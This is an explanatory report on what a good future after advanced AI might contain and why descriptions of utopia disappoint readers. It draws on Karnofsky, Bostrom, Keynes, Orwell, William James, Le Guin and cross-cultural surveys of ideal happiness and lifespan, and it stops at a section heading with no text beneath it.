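# Utopia and Fun Theory: What a Good Future After Advanced AI Would Contain, and Why It Is Hard to Describe

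## What is meant by utopia, and why does advanced AI raise the question?

A utopia is an imagined society much better than any that exists. Writers have described utopias since antiquity, but for most of that time poverty, disease and the need for hard labour stood in the way of building one. Some philosophers and researchers now think that sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could remove those obstacles. If they are right, what people's lives would contain afterwards, and whether those lives would be worth living, are now practical questions and no longer mostly subjects for fiction.

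Almost anyone can list evils they would abolish, such as cancer, hunger, war or a job they hate, but few people can describe a world without them that they would want to live in. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* by quoting a summary of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose a new place to work each day, eat and sleep well, and spend the rest of their time on activities such as music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement on life today, at least for most people, but when he pictures the whole community, he imagines fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain.

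He is one reader, reacting to an encyclopedia summary rather than the novel, so this proves little by itself. But the complaint is common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, opened his work on the subject by noting that many critics, including George Orwell, had said that authors are bad at imagining utopias where anyone would want to live. GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory* quotes the passage, in which Yudkowsky adds that this failure may drain people's motivation to work for a better future. Karnofsky has a similar worry that people who think only about how badly the future could go will misjudge how much is at stake.

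### No place and good place

Thomas More, an English lawyer and statesman, coined the word "utopia" for his 1516 book about a fictional island. CTMS Publishers' *Notes and Commentary on Utopia* (2023) explains that the word combines the Greek *ou* ("not") and *topos* ("place") to mean "no place", but a listener can also hear *eu* ("good") and take it to mean "good place". More's original title, *Nusquama*, had only the first meaning. The early editions made the pun explicit in a short poem attributed to "Anemolius", a name meaning "windy". In the poem, the island claims to surpass Plato's city and deserve the name "Eutopie". The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia* does not settle who wrote the poem, but CTMS Publishers cite two translators who think More probably did.

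More's friend Erasmus wrote in 1519 that the purpose of *Utopia* was to show why commonwealths go wrong. On that reading, the book that named the genre was in large part a list of evils. Another humanist, Guillaume Budé, added another pun, "Udepotia", or "Neverness". It fits the modern discussion fairly well, because authors now put the good place in the future instead of on an island.

In this report, utopia means a future profoundly better than the present, though not necessarily perfect or finished. Karnofsky has in mind possible futures that are much better than the present and draw on greater wealth, knowledge and technology than anyone has today. He excludes communes that people could found now and reforms that a government could pass now. Yudkowsky sometimes writes "eutopia", which means "good place" without the added sense of "no place" that "utopia" carries.

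### Describing, specifying and showing possible

Arguments about utopia often conflate three tasks: describing a good future in a way that appeals to people, specifying it precisely enough to aim at, and showing that neither physics nor human nature rules it out. An author can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

Skinner's *Walden Two* is fairly specific. Its community has a points system that trades unpleasant work for extra leisure, a written code of self-control, and counsellors to supervise behaviour. Karnofsky liked it less with each added detail. *Letter from Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), takes nearly the opposite approach. Its narrator is a possible future self who reminds present-day readers of the best moment of their lives and tells them that it was only a hint of what could be. The narrator is eager to attract readers but offers "no blueprint",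 no timetable and no roadmap. He asserts that his existence "breaks no law of nature", with little argument, though a reader could accept this and still find the letter unmoving.

Karnofsky suspects that a description of life today would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, although he thinks today's world is probably much better on the whole. If he is right, a world can be both good and possible even when its description repels people.

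It follows that failing to describe an appealing utopia does not show that none is possible, and failing to plan one does not show that there is nothing to hope for. Karnofsky thinks the trouble lies in describing utopias, not in the idea itself. But explaining why descriptions fail does not show that a future worth describing is available. However, if gifted writers keep failing to imagine an attractive world, that is weak evidence that the things people want are incompatible.

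### The main authors

Much of the recent discussion comes from four writers. Bostrom wrote the first version of his letter around 2006, revised it as late as 2020, and published a book on the subject, *Deep Utopia*, in 2024. Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts between December 2008 and January 2009 developing what he calls fun theory, an account of what a life must contain to stay worth living once ordinary problems are solved. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 about how technology could transform human life, and his posts on describing and visualising utopia are part of the same project. In *Actually possible*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes concrete utopias, which give specific and often familiar detail, from sublime ones, which stress how far a good future would exceed present understanding. The later writers read and cite the earlier ones, so their agreement should count for less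 than agreement among four independent writers.

### Keynes on his grandchildren's leisure

The worry about what comes after abundance is older than computers. The economist John Maynard Keynes described it in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which he first gave as a talk in 1928 and published in October 1930, during the Great Depression.

His argument starts from compound growth. He reckoned that capital growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies seven and a half times in a century (the exact figure is about 7.2). Allowing for steady technical improvement as well, he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would rise between four and eight times in a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He then distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because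 meeting those needs would lift them above their neighbours. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that growth might soon satisfy the absolute ones. Provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population, he concluded that humanity could solve its economic problem, or come within sight of solving it, within the century.

Keynes viewed this prospect with dread. He thought evolution had shaped human beings for the struggle to subsist, so ending that struggle would take away their traditional purpose. They would then face what he called their permanent problem of how to use freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He feared a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence was slight. He pointed to well-to-do wives who had lost their customary tasks to wealth, and to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had made a mess of their leisure.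 He also quoted a charwoman's comic epitaph, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever in a heaven where others sing. Keynes remarked that such a life would be tolerable only for those involved in the singing, and that few people can sing. As a stopgap he suggested a fifteen-hour week, with the remaining work spread as widely as possible.

Pecchi and Piga, in *Revisiting Keynes*, a volume of economists' judgements on the essay, count the rise in living standards among the things Keynes got right. The leisure he predicted did not arrive, and the economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, calls the prediction about work far off the mark. Keynes's distinction between needs may explain part of the error, if people went on working to keep up with one another. The error doesn't settle whether Keynes was right to worry that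 people would waste their leisure, because most people have never had as much of it as he predicted.

### The premise the modern authors share

Keynes assumed that some useful work would remain to share out and that people would remain much like those he knew. Modern writers drop both assumptions. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks readers to suppose that humanity safely and ethically develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and uses it well. Human labour then becomes obsolete and human nature becomes "fully malleable". Hammerton (2024), in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, points out that earlier utopias had already done away with work and scarcity. Bostrom goes further by supposing that AI could do almost anything a person might consider doing, and do it better, including pursuing that person's own enrichment. Bostrom calls the result a "solved world".

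The ability to change human beings matters as much as the machines do. In his letter, Bostrom asks for three technological transformations: control over ageing and disease, larger minds, and a direct increase in well-being through changes to the brain. A society capable of the third would not have to accept the nervous breakdown Keynes feared, because it could treat boredom as a medical problem. Whether it should is a separate question, and Bostrom's narrator recommends caution, arguing that every emotion has a function.

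Superintelligence may never arrive, or it may arrive and turn out badly, or it may make a few people rich and leave the rest as they were. But the ethical question of what would be worth having if the practical obstacles were removed does not depend on when that might happen or how likely it is.

### Digital people

Some writers add a stranger possibility, minds like ours that run on computers, which Karnofsky (2021) calls digital people in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. His *Digital People FAQ* introduces the idea with a video game from the late 1990s that crudely simulated the American football player Jerry Rice. If the designers had kept improving the simulated Rice until he joked with his virtual children and filed his virtual taxes exactly as the real one would, he would have a mind that worked just like the real Rice's.

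Digital people could copy themselves, run faster or slower than biological humans, live in whatever surroundings their software provided, and avoid aging. In Karnofsky's account, they could be free of hunger, disease and violence, and would need nothing material except computing power. They could also experiment on their own lives. For example, someone unsure about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years and then ask the copy how it went. But a tyrant who ran the server could force copies to work, or program the environment to reset itself whenever the tyrant was about to lose power. Karnofsky concludes that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that the outcome might depend on how it begins.

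Nobody can make a digital person today, and Karnofsky allows that it may be impossible. Engineers would have to observe in detail what a brain does, write software that reproduces it, run that software, and supply a virtual body and world. He expects the neuroscience to be the hardest part and sees no sign that it is close. But AI might speed up research enough to make the technology possible within decades.

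Whether digital people would feel anything is a philosophical question. Karnofsky argues that they would. He imagines having his neurons replaced one at a time with electronic parts that send exactly the same signals, so that his behaviour never changes. If his experience were fading, he would notice and could say so, but that would be a change in behaviour, so he concludes that his experience does not fade. The weak point is the assumption that a person whose experience faded would notice and be able to report it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can reply that he would keep reporting experience even as it faded. The answer matters a great deal because a galaxy of simulations that seemed content but felt nothing would contain very little that was good for anyone in it.

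### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Any claim that life in a solved world would be good, or empty, relies on some view of what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the standard views into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire.

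The three theories agree about many ordinary lives, since people tend to want friends and to enjoy having them. They disagree about the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine gives its user any experiences she likes for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she is on it. Suppose she wants to write a great novel, and the machine gives her the experience of writing one. If that brings her more pleasure than her real life would, a hedonist should say that plugging in is good for her. A desire theorist can object that she wanted to write a novel and has not written one, even if she believes she has. On this view, a user who only ever wanted the experience would lose nothing. An objective list theorist can add that the would-be novelist has no real achievements or friends in the machine and is badly mistaken about her own situation.

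Most people's first reaction to the experience machine counts against hedonism. Hedonists can reply that a strong aversion to the machine may be a useful habit of mind rather than an insight into value, because people get more pleasure from writing or playing games when they value those activities for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the example.

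Each theory has hard cases, and advanced technology makes some of them less remote. If only pleasure counts, and more is always better, then a barely sentient oyster that lives long enough has a better life than a human who lives eighty rich years. A society that had conquered ageing could offer very long lives of mild contentment. Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a fierce craving every morning, and is always free. On a simple desire theory, taking it would improve a life by adding thousands of satisfied desires, yet it seems to add nothing of value. Anyone able to edit human motivation could produce the same result without the drug. More refined theories count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, but John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept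 that counting grass would then be the best life for her. Objective list theorists can deny this, but they must then say that some things are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some of them soften this by saying that the goods on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

Digital people would live in something close to Nozick's machine, modified so that users share a virtual world, talk to each other and make genuine choices. Many opponents of hedonism think these changes are not enough. But a digital novelist could write a real book that other people could read, so the desire theorist's original objection would not apply to her.

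## Why do descriptions of utopia disappoint?

Readers can agree with every improvement in a utopia and still dislike the whole. Karnofsky thinks that detailed descriptions put people off in three ways. They sound dull, because a world without serious problems seems to leave its people nothing to struggle against. They sound homogeneous, because an author can describe only a few ways of living. They also sound alien, because the imagined world differs from the reader's own in too many ways at once. He doesn't blame bad writing, and if he is right, a better novelist would have the same problem.

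He reached this view after looking for people who discussed utopia seriously and finding few. The only relevant academic field he found, utopian studies, grew out of literary criticism. When he asked people at the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies why they had come, they commonly said it was close by. Much of the talk there was about dystopia, and he often sensed that people used "utopian" as an insult for anyone naive enough to think they knew how the world should work.

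### Dull, homogeneous and alien

People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, or just from contending with them. Karnofsky adds that friendship depends on trouble too, since friends joke at somebody's expense and grow closer by solving a problem or just suffering it together. When he thinks about his own life, he thinks largely of what he hopes for, what makes him nervous and what he has got through. Most utopias seem to have less room for all this, and he suspects that he then imagines, without quite noticing, that his relationships have changed as well. A reader may therefore picture a life without jokes even if the author has abolished only disease and poverty.

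The impression of uniformity arises because an author who wants readers to picture a day in utopia has to describe particular work, meals and pastimes, and any particular way of life appeals to only a small fraction of people. Suppose everyone in the book spends the evening on chess and music. A reader who dislikes both will wonder whether people like her no longer exist or have learned to like chess, and either way she will start to suspect that somebody arranged it. Karnofsky thinks that almost any large change in how people live will sound like a loss of choice when a reader imagines it applying to everyone. That might be why utopias often feel totalitarian, and why there may be more books about dystopias that call themselves utopias than about utopias.

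The third problem, alienness, is more general. People value many things about their lives that they could not easily name, so no author can promise to keep them all. A fictional world is much less detailed than the real one, and a reader who imagines living there may feel that something is missing without being able to say what. Karnofsky thinks most people are conservative in a non-political sense: they prefer to improve things a step at a time, and they cannot easily picture a world many steps away or feel at home in it. Some of this resistance is status quo bias, the preference for a state of affairs because it already exists, but a reader who misses something valuable that the author forgot to mention is not biased.

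An author can make a utopia less dull by putting challenges back, and less uniform by describing several ways of life. Making it less alien is harder, because every further improvement also makes it stranger.

### *Walden Two* and *Brave New World*

Karnofsky first pictures *Walden Two* as a place of fake smiles and half-hearted tennis, and the picture gets worse when the summary moves from leisure to customs. The community has no nuclear families and raises its children communally, and Karnofsky imagines having to be friends with everyone he doesn't like. He says the norm of free affection isn't helping. Members are not allowed to thank one another personally, and the "Walden Code" encourages them to credit their achievements to the community.

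By now the place reminds him of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 dystopian novel, and *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Ken Kesey's novel about a psychiatric hospital. The lack of physical force does not comfort him. He imagines that everyone is scared to challenge the rules and that nobody knows where the enforcement comes from.

This is a vivid record of how one reader moves from boredom to dread, but it does not show that detail itself repels readers. The later sentences of the summary are more detailed than the earlier ones, but they also describe stranger customs and more rules. A few sentences about a member's untidy kitchen or her feud with her brother would have added detail too, and might have made the community more attractive. The summary's wording also gives readers reason to be suspicious. It describes members as "apparently" self-motivated and their code as both mandated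 and self-enforced, and this wording comes from an encyclopedia editor rather than from Skinner.

Huxley's *Brave New World* starts from conditions that ought to produce a utopia: advanced technology, great wealth and peace. Many of its characters insist that they live in one. Karnofsky finds all three of the off-putting qualities he describes in the novel, in extreme form. The state engineers and raises every child. Romantic choice seems to have disappeared along with monogamy. When an official asks some boys whether any of them has ever had to wait long for something he desired, one recalls waiting nearly four weeks for a girl, and agrees that the strong emotion this caused was horrible. The boys' contempt for ordinary bad feelings and their wooden speech make them seem alien.

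The best-known exchange is about dullness. A character known as the Savage, who grew up outside this society, tells Mustapha Mond, one of its controllers, that he does not want comfort. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and goes on to list what comes with it, including old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger and typhoid. The Savage claims them all. (Karnofsky interjects: "Including typhoid!")

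Karnofsky suspects that the turn from utopia to dystopia, for which readers often admire Huxley's *Brave New World*, "writes itself", because people already worry that any future described in detail is dull, uniform and strange. Mond also offers a false choice between comfort without poetry and poetry with typhoid, since people can be vaccinated against typhoid and still read poems. Much of what is wrong with Huxley's world comes from policies that wealth and peace do not require, such as state control of childhood. The novel is therefore a weak argument against abundance, though a good one against those policies. The Savage's demand for real danger is harder to answer, because a society that had removed all serious risk could not meet it.

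### The abstract-concrete dilemma

If detail causes the trouble, an author could leave it out. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) does roughly this. It describes a framework in which people form their own communities and may leave any they dislike. Because the book doesn't specify daily life, readers can imagine keeping whatever they love about their own lives. When Karnofsky surveyed people about several imagined utopias, the one that scored best was also about freedom. He counts Bostrom's letter as another abstract utopia.

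A reader who tries to picture everyone living as they choose will picture nothing in particular, and few people long for a place they cannot picture. An author can stress freedom, stay vague and leave readers unmoved, or describe a particular way of life and risk making it sound dull, homogeneous and alien. Karnofsky calls this a kind of paradox, though it is more of a trade-off, since an author can choose how much detail to give. He proposes a spectrum of utopias to handle it.

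He thinks the most successful modern utopias are *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which are about a rich and peaceful spacefaring civilisation. In both, most of the action takes place where the advanced society meets hostile ones. The writers get their conflict and concrete detail from outside the utopia, so the audience sees little of ordinary life within it.

### Orwell on happiness as relief

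George Orwell offered an earlier diagnosis in "Can Socialists Be Happy?" (1943), which he published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman. Karnofsky dates the essay to 1948, but it appeared in the week before Christmas 1943, and in it Orwell reminds his readers that thousands of men will spend Christmas Day bleeding to death in the Russian snow.

Orwell begins with the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. He thinks they seem happy in a way that the citizens of utopias do not. They are in high spirits because for once they have enough to eat, though pawnshops and sweated labour remain in the background. Readers believe in their happiness because Dickens describes it as incomplete.

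Orwell thought that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed, however gifted the author. H. G. Wells's utopias abolish war, dirt, disease and overwork, which everybody wants abolished, yet nobody wants to live in them. William Morris's *News from Nowhere* leaves behind "a sort of watery melancholy". Orwell considered the early parts of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* probably the most devastating attack on human society ever written. But when Swift tried to describe creatures he admired, he produced the Houyhnhnms, rational horses who avoid fuss, choose their mates on eugenic principles and seem somewhat glad to die. Preachers could terrify a congregation with Hell, but could offer only gold, jewels and hymns when they described Heaven.

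Orwell concludes that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. This would explain why ideas of paradise change from one age to another. When most people were overworked and poor, they pictured Heaven as a place of endless rest, paved with gold. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring meant green vegetables, milk and fresh meat after months of salt pork. Orwell compares utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. They try to make permanent something that was valuable only because it was temporary.

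His examples support the claim about describing happiness much better than they support any claim about living happily. Many families now eat as well every week as the Cratchits did at Christmas. Very few of these families would trade places with the Cratchits, even though a chapter about their weekly dinners would be dull and they probably enjoy each dinner less than the Cratchits enjoyed their goose. Felt happiness tends to drift back towards its old level after circumstances change, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation.

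Orwell was a socialist who wanted a world in which Scrooge's dividends and Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would both be unthinkable. He responded to the failure of utopian writing by denying that happiness is the goal. The real objective of socialism, he wrote, is human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and trying to foresee in detail what comes afterwards "merely confuses the issue". But he thought the failure did harm. He believed that avoiding a world like Wells's had become a conscious political motive, and that the wish to avoid a too rational and too comfortable world was one of the sources of fascism.

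### James at Chautauqua

Orwell's examples come from literature and art, so they may show only that good lives are hard to depict. The American psychologist and philosopher William James (1899) had a similar reaction to a real place. In his lecture "What Makes a Life Significant", he recalls going for a day to the Assembly Grounds at Chautauqua, a lakeside centre for adult education in upstate New York, and staying for a week. It was a town of many thousands of people, with a college, daily lectures, every sort of athletic exercise, a chorus of seven hundred voices and constantly running soda fountains. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police.

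James spent a happy week at Chautauqua and was surprised to feel relieved when he left. The order seemed too tame and the goodness too uninspiring, and he wanted to take his chances again in the outside world "with all its sins and sufferings". This puzzled him, because Chautauqua had achieved, on a small scale, everything that civilisation was striving for. He decided that it lacked struggle. Onlookers, he thought, want to see a battle between good and evil whose outcome is in doubt, and at Chautauqua good had won so completely that no sign of the battle remained.

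He soon had second thoughts when, from a train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on the edge of an iron structure and realized that he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He had overlooked the heroism on every railway bridge and freight train because he expected it to look as it does in romances. Later in the lecture he applies the same correction to Chautauqua, where he is sure that people had some inner stress and vital virtue that a visitor could not see. He ends by arguing that a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it, and that people have the chance to live this way wherever they are.

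Anyone reading about a utopia is also a remote spectator. A description of Chautauqua's soda fountains leaves out the man trying to finish a difficult translation and the woman deciding whether to leave her husband, though James may have sat next to such people at lectures. His first reaction still deserves some weight because he had seen the place himself, but it is weaker evidence about living there, since he was on a week's holiday and could go home.

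### Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is about a happy city and a reader who won't believe in it. In the first half, the narrator describes a summer festival but keeps stopping to assure the reader that the citizens are not simple and keep no slaves. The narrator lets the reader decide whether the city has advanced technology, and even add an orgy if it would help. In a passage that Angelus News quotes, the narrator admits failing: "I wish I could convince you." The narrator also blames a bad habit of thinking happiness stupid, as if "only pain is intellectual, only evil interesting."

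Then the narrator asks whether readers believe in the city, answers "No?" for them, and describes one more thing. A child lives in filth and terror in a basement in Omelas, and everyone's happiness depends on the child staying there. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few walk away, towards a place the narrator cannot describe at all.

Teachers usually treat Le Guin's story as a moral problem. Spencer Case (2022), in *Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas"*, introduces it by asking when, if ever, it is right to sacrifice someone for the greater good. A blogger called Tobias, in *Omelas Is Perfectly Misread*, thinks this misses the main point. He notes that Le Guin never explains how the child's misery keeps the city happy, which is an odd omission if the bargain is what matters. After describing the child, the narrator asks the reader, "Now do you believe them? Are they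 not more credible?", which is a question about plausibility rather than ethics. On this reading, people don't believe in a purely happy city until it has a victim. Tobias adds that the usual interpretation supports this, because readers remember the child and forget the festival.

This reading has since spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2026* (2026) quotes Spencer Nitkey, who calls the story a critique of its reader. Nitkey interprets walking away from Omelas as rejecting the idea that goodness must depend on hidden suffering. A reply to Tobias, *One Does Not Simply Walk Away from Omelas*, agrees that the catch makes the city believable and treats this as the point of the story. Tobias himself is less sure, partly because the people who walk away at the end do nothing for the child, which doesn't fit either interpretation well.

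Le Guin's own comments favour the moral reading. As Tobias acknowledges, she said the story came from another of James's ideas, in which millions live happily on condition that one lost soul remains in torture. She called it "the dilemma of the American conscience". Her account doesn't rule out other readings, but the story can't show that readers disbelieve in happy cities, because the narrator answers for them. A fair test would give some people only the first half and others the whole story, then ask both groups how believable they found Omelas.

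Disbelief is also a different complaint from Karnofsky's. He believes in *Walden Two* well enough to be sure that he would hate it, whereas a reader might not believe in Omelas without the child and still want to live there. The narrator's offer to let readers choose the city's technology and pleasures is a small example of an abstract utopia, and by the narrator's own account it fails to convince.

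### Telling the explanations apart

Utopias may disappoint partly because stories need conflict. The success of *Star Trek* and the Culture novels fits this explanation. If it were the only reason, a utopia should disappoint as a novel but still appeal as a plan or a place to visit. But Karnofsky recoiled from an encyclopedia summary, and James was relieved to leave a real town.

If happiness itself needs contrast, as Orwell thought, then good things should please less as they become permanent, and descriptions of utopia should work better when they include hardship. The Cratchits fit this pattern, as does James, who enjoyed Chautauqua as a change from the world and then enjoyed returning to the world for the same reason. But one good thing can also provide contrast with another. People who tire of one piece of music can enjoy a different one without suffering in between. A utopia with enough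 variety might provide contrast in this way, a possibility Orwell leaves out when he describes happiness as relief.

Orwell observes that writers do much better with Hell than with Heaven, which a general weakness at imagining distant worlds would not explain. But imagination may still be the problem, because a convincing Hell needs only pain, whereas a good life needs many things together, some of which nobody can name. If so, familiar and varied detail should make a utopia more attractive, and so should getting to know it. Chautauqua is mixed evidence, because James was still glad to leave after a week there, but he later decided that he had failed to see what was going on inside the people.

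Distrust learned from history can also explain why utopias seem sinister, though it does little to explain why they seem boring. Twentieth-century governments killed millions of people in pursuit of ideal societies, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that utopian planning tends towards violence. If this history made readers distrust utopias, they should object more to codes and supervisors than to leisure, and readers before the twentieth century should have objected less. Karnofsky's horror at the Walden Code fits the first prediction. But Swift wrote about his dreary horses in 1726 and James complained about Chautauqua in the 1890s, which counts against the second. James also found the place tame and did not fear a tyrant.

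The remaining possibility is that utopias sound bad because they would be bad. If so, people living in one should come to dislike it, and keep disliking it as they got to know it better. None of these cases tests that, because readers of *Walden Two* have not lived there and James spent only a week at Chautauqua. A test would need evidence about people who spend years in unusual comfort and security. Keynes did look at such people, but he had little more than impressions of the idle rich.

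No single explanation accounts for all of the disappointment. Utopias seem to bore readers mostly because they lack contrast and are seen from a spectator's distance, and to feel menacing mostly because of their uniformity and what readers know of history. The difference matters to anyone trying to write a better utopia, because an adventurous plot would not reassure a reader who suspects that the citizens are afraid to complain.

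### Does sounding bad mean being bad?

Karnofsky suspects that today's world would have horrified people a thousand years ago, and perhaps even fifty years ago. That suspicion is the best reason to doubt that a world which sounds bad would be bad. A villager in the year 1000 might hear that in a modern city most people live among strangers, many never pray, the young leave their parents to work for companies whose owners they will never meet, and the old often die in hospital wards instead of at home. She might well pity them. Yet few parents in that city ever bury a child, as many in her village have. Rejecting the city because it sounded horrifying would have meant giving up that improvement too.

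The villager and people alive today can agree that at least some changes are improvements, even if the values they grew up with bias each of them toward their own world. The villager would not need modern values to see that it is good for children to survive.

Some of her horror might also be justified. She might be appalled, as many people are today, by weapons that can burn a city in minutes, by sheds in which thousands of animals never see daylight, or by how many old people live alone. If she thought the neglect of God was the worst feature of all, a modern believer might agree. Karnofsky's claim that the present is better on the whole is compatible with this, because she could be wrong about the modern world overall and still be right about several parts of it.

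A reader's dislike is better evidence about particular features of a utopia than about the whole. A feature counts against a utopia if it would harm the people living there. A taboo on saying thank you plausibly would. Fear of complaining certainly would, but Karnofsky added that fear himself, and the summary of *Walden Two* doesn't mention it. A custom's strangeness is weak evidence against it, because every large improvement in history would have seemed strange to somebody. A reader's boredom is harder to dismiss, because if the citizens were bored too, their lives would be worse. Whether they would be bored depends on what there was to do and who they did it with, and a list of abolished evils doesn't describe either.

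## What do people say they want from a perfect world?

Orwell, James and Karnofsky each described one articulate man's reaction to a supposedly good world, but a few researchers have surveyed larger groups. Karnofsky ran an informal survey through Positly, an online service that finds survey participants. He showed several hundred people a set of utopias, some from existing writings and some of his own. No utopia's average rating reached 4 on a five-point scale.

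The highest-scoring world gives people as much freedom as possible, letting them do whatever they want if they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy or sell anything and choose their children's education, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they want. The high score surprised Karnofsky, because most of his respondents were on the political left. A utopia he had written that centered on government scored very badly.

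The winning description also promises that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. A version without those promises still came third, so freedom seems to have some appeal without them. But the full version scored below 4, which is odd because a respondent who believed the promises would have had little to object to. Perhaps many didn't believe that a world where people can sell anything would turn out that way.

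Single improvements scored much higher. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports scores of 4.5 or higher for "no one goes hungry" and for the absence of violent conflict and of discrimination by race or gender. Arithmetic may explain part of the gap. If a utopia has five features, and 90 per cent of readers like each one independently of the others, only 59 per cent will like all five. A long description gives nearly everyone something to dislike, even if each feature is popular.

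The survey is only suggestive. Karnofsky did not draw a random sample, and the government utopia may have failed because of how he wrote it. The averages also don't show how much people disagreed. A score of 3.5 could mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that some people loved the description and others hated it. Karnofsky thinks utopias put people off by sounding homogeneous, and if he is right, opinions should be divided.

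### How much of a good thing is enough?

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) ran two much larger surveys, reported in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, to test what they call the maximization principle. This is the assumption that people would want as much as possible of anything good if nothing practical stopped them. The alternative is that people would set a limit even in a perfect world, as Aristotle recommended when he placed the ideal between excess and deficiency.

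The first survey covered 2,392 adults in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and could write in any number for their ideal IQ and lifespan. The researchers asked about lifespan twice, first telling participants to assume they would age normally, and then to assume they could take a magic pill that gave eternal youth. Participants could write "forever" both times.

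Most people chose ideals for themselves that were well short of the maximum, with averages mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose maximal happiness. The mean ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers lowered a few enormous answers to 228, which they give as the highest score ever recorded. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with eternal youth. Even then, only 29.3 per cent wanted to live forever.

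The wording of the scales may explain some of this restraint. A score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and a woman who wants to be able to grieve when her father dies has a good reason to choose less. Continuous pleasure would make it hard to concentrate on anything else, and unshakeable self-esteem sounds like conceit. The top of the health scale meant being completely healthy, which has no such drawback, and far more people chose it. So the answers about happiness may show that people want to keep some sadness, not that they want less happiness than they could have.

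The IQ question came with a diagram that labelled 130 "above average intelligence" and 160 "exceptionally gifted". The researchers told participants that IQ has no maximum, but the diagram gave them little reason to consider a score of 300. IQ also measures how a person compares with others, so someone might choose 120 because she wants to be clever and still enjoy talking to her friends. She might answer differently if everyone she knew could become more intelligent too.

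### Differences between cultures

Hornsey and colleagues predicted that people would have more moderate ideals for themselves in "holistic" cultures, their term for places influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. In their account, these traditions teach that good and bad experiences depend on each other, that everything changes, and that a person is part of a network of relationships. Someone who thinks this way might find it futile or immature to want the maximum for herself.

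The prediction held, but the difference was modest. In the first survey, the average ideal for the self was 74 in the four holistic regions and 80 in the other five. A second survey covered 27 nations and found averages of 72 and 78. (The abstract gives 6,239 participants for this survey, but the text gives a final sample of 5,650 after exclusions.) In both surveys, the cultural grouping explained only about 3 or 4 per cent of the variation between people that remained after adjusting for age, sex, income, education and politics, so where someone lives is a poor predictor of how much happiness or freedom she will choose.

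Participants also rated nine ideals for their own society, including equality of opportunity, morality, low crime and technological progress. Here the difference between cultures almost disappeared, with averages of 71 and 73 in the first survey. The second found no reliable overall difference either, although people in holistic cultures wanted somewhat less freedom and creativity in society. These results offer some hope that people from different traditions could agree on a good society, but the evidence is weak because two people can both choose 75 for freedom and mean different things by it. The researchers also suggest that people may find it harder to imagine perfection for a whole society, which would make their answers noisier and differences harder to detect.

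Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the cultural difference arose because people in some countries avoid the ends of any scale. First, this habit should also have lowered the ratings for society, and it did not. Second, people in Indonesia and the Philippines, two Asian countries outside the holistic group, gave some of the highest ideals for themselves of all 27 nations. Third, the difference also appeared for IQ and lifespan, where participants wrote their own numbers.

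The IQ answers give the weakest support. In the second survey the gap was only about 3 points, and South Koreans, who had the lowest ideals for the self of any nation, gave the third-highest ideal IQ. The lifespan gap was larger. In both surveys, the median ideal lifespan, assuming eternal youth, was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

But the lifespan figures for single countries differ widely between surveys. The Chinese median with eternal youth was 199.5 years in the first survey, the highest of the nine regions, and 120 in the second. Peru's rose from 150 to 500. When nearly half of a sample writes "forever", a few more such answers can move the median a long way, so these figures are very weak evidence of how long people in China or Peru want to live.

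### The experience machine, forwards and backwards

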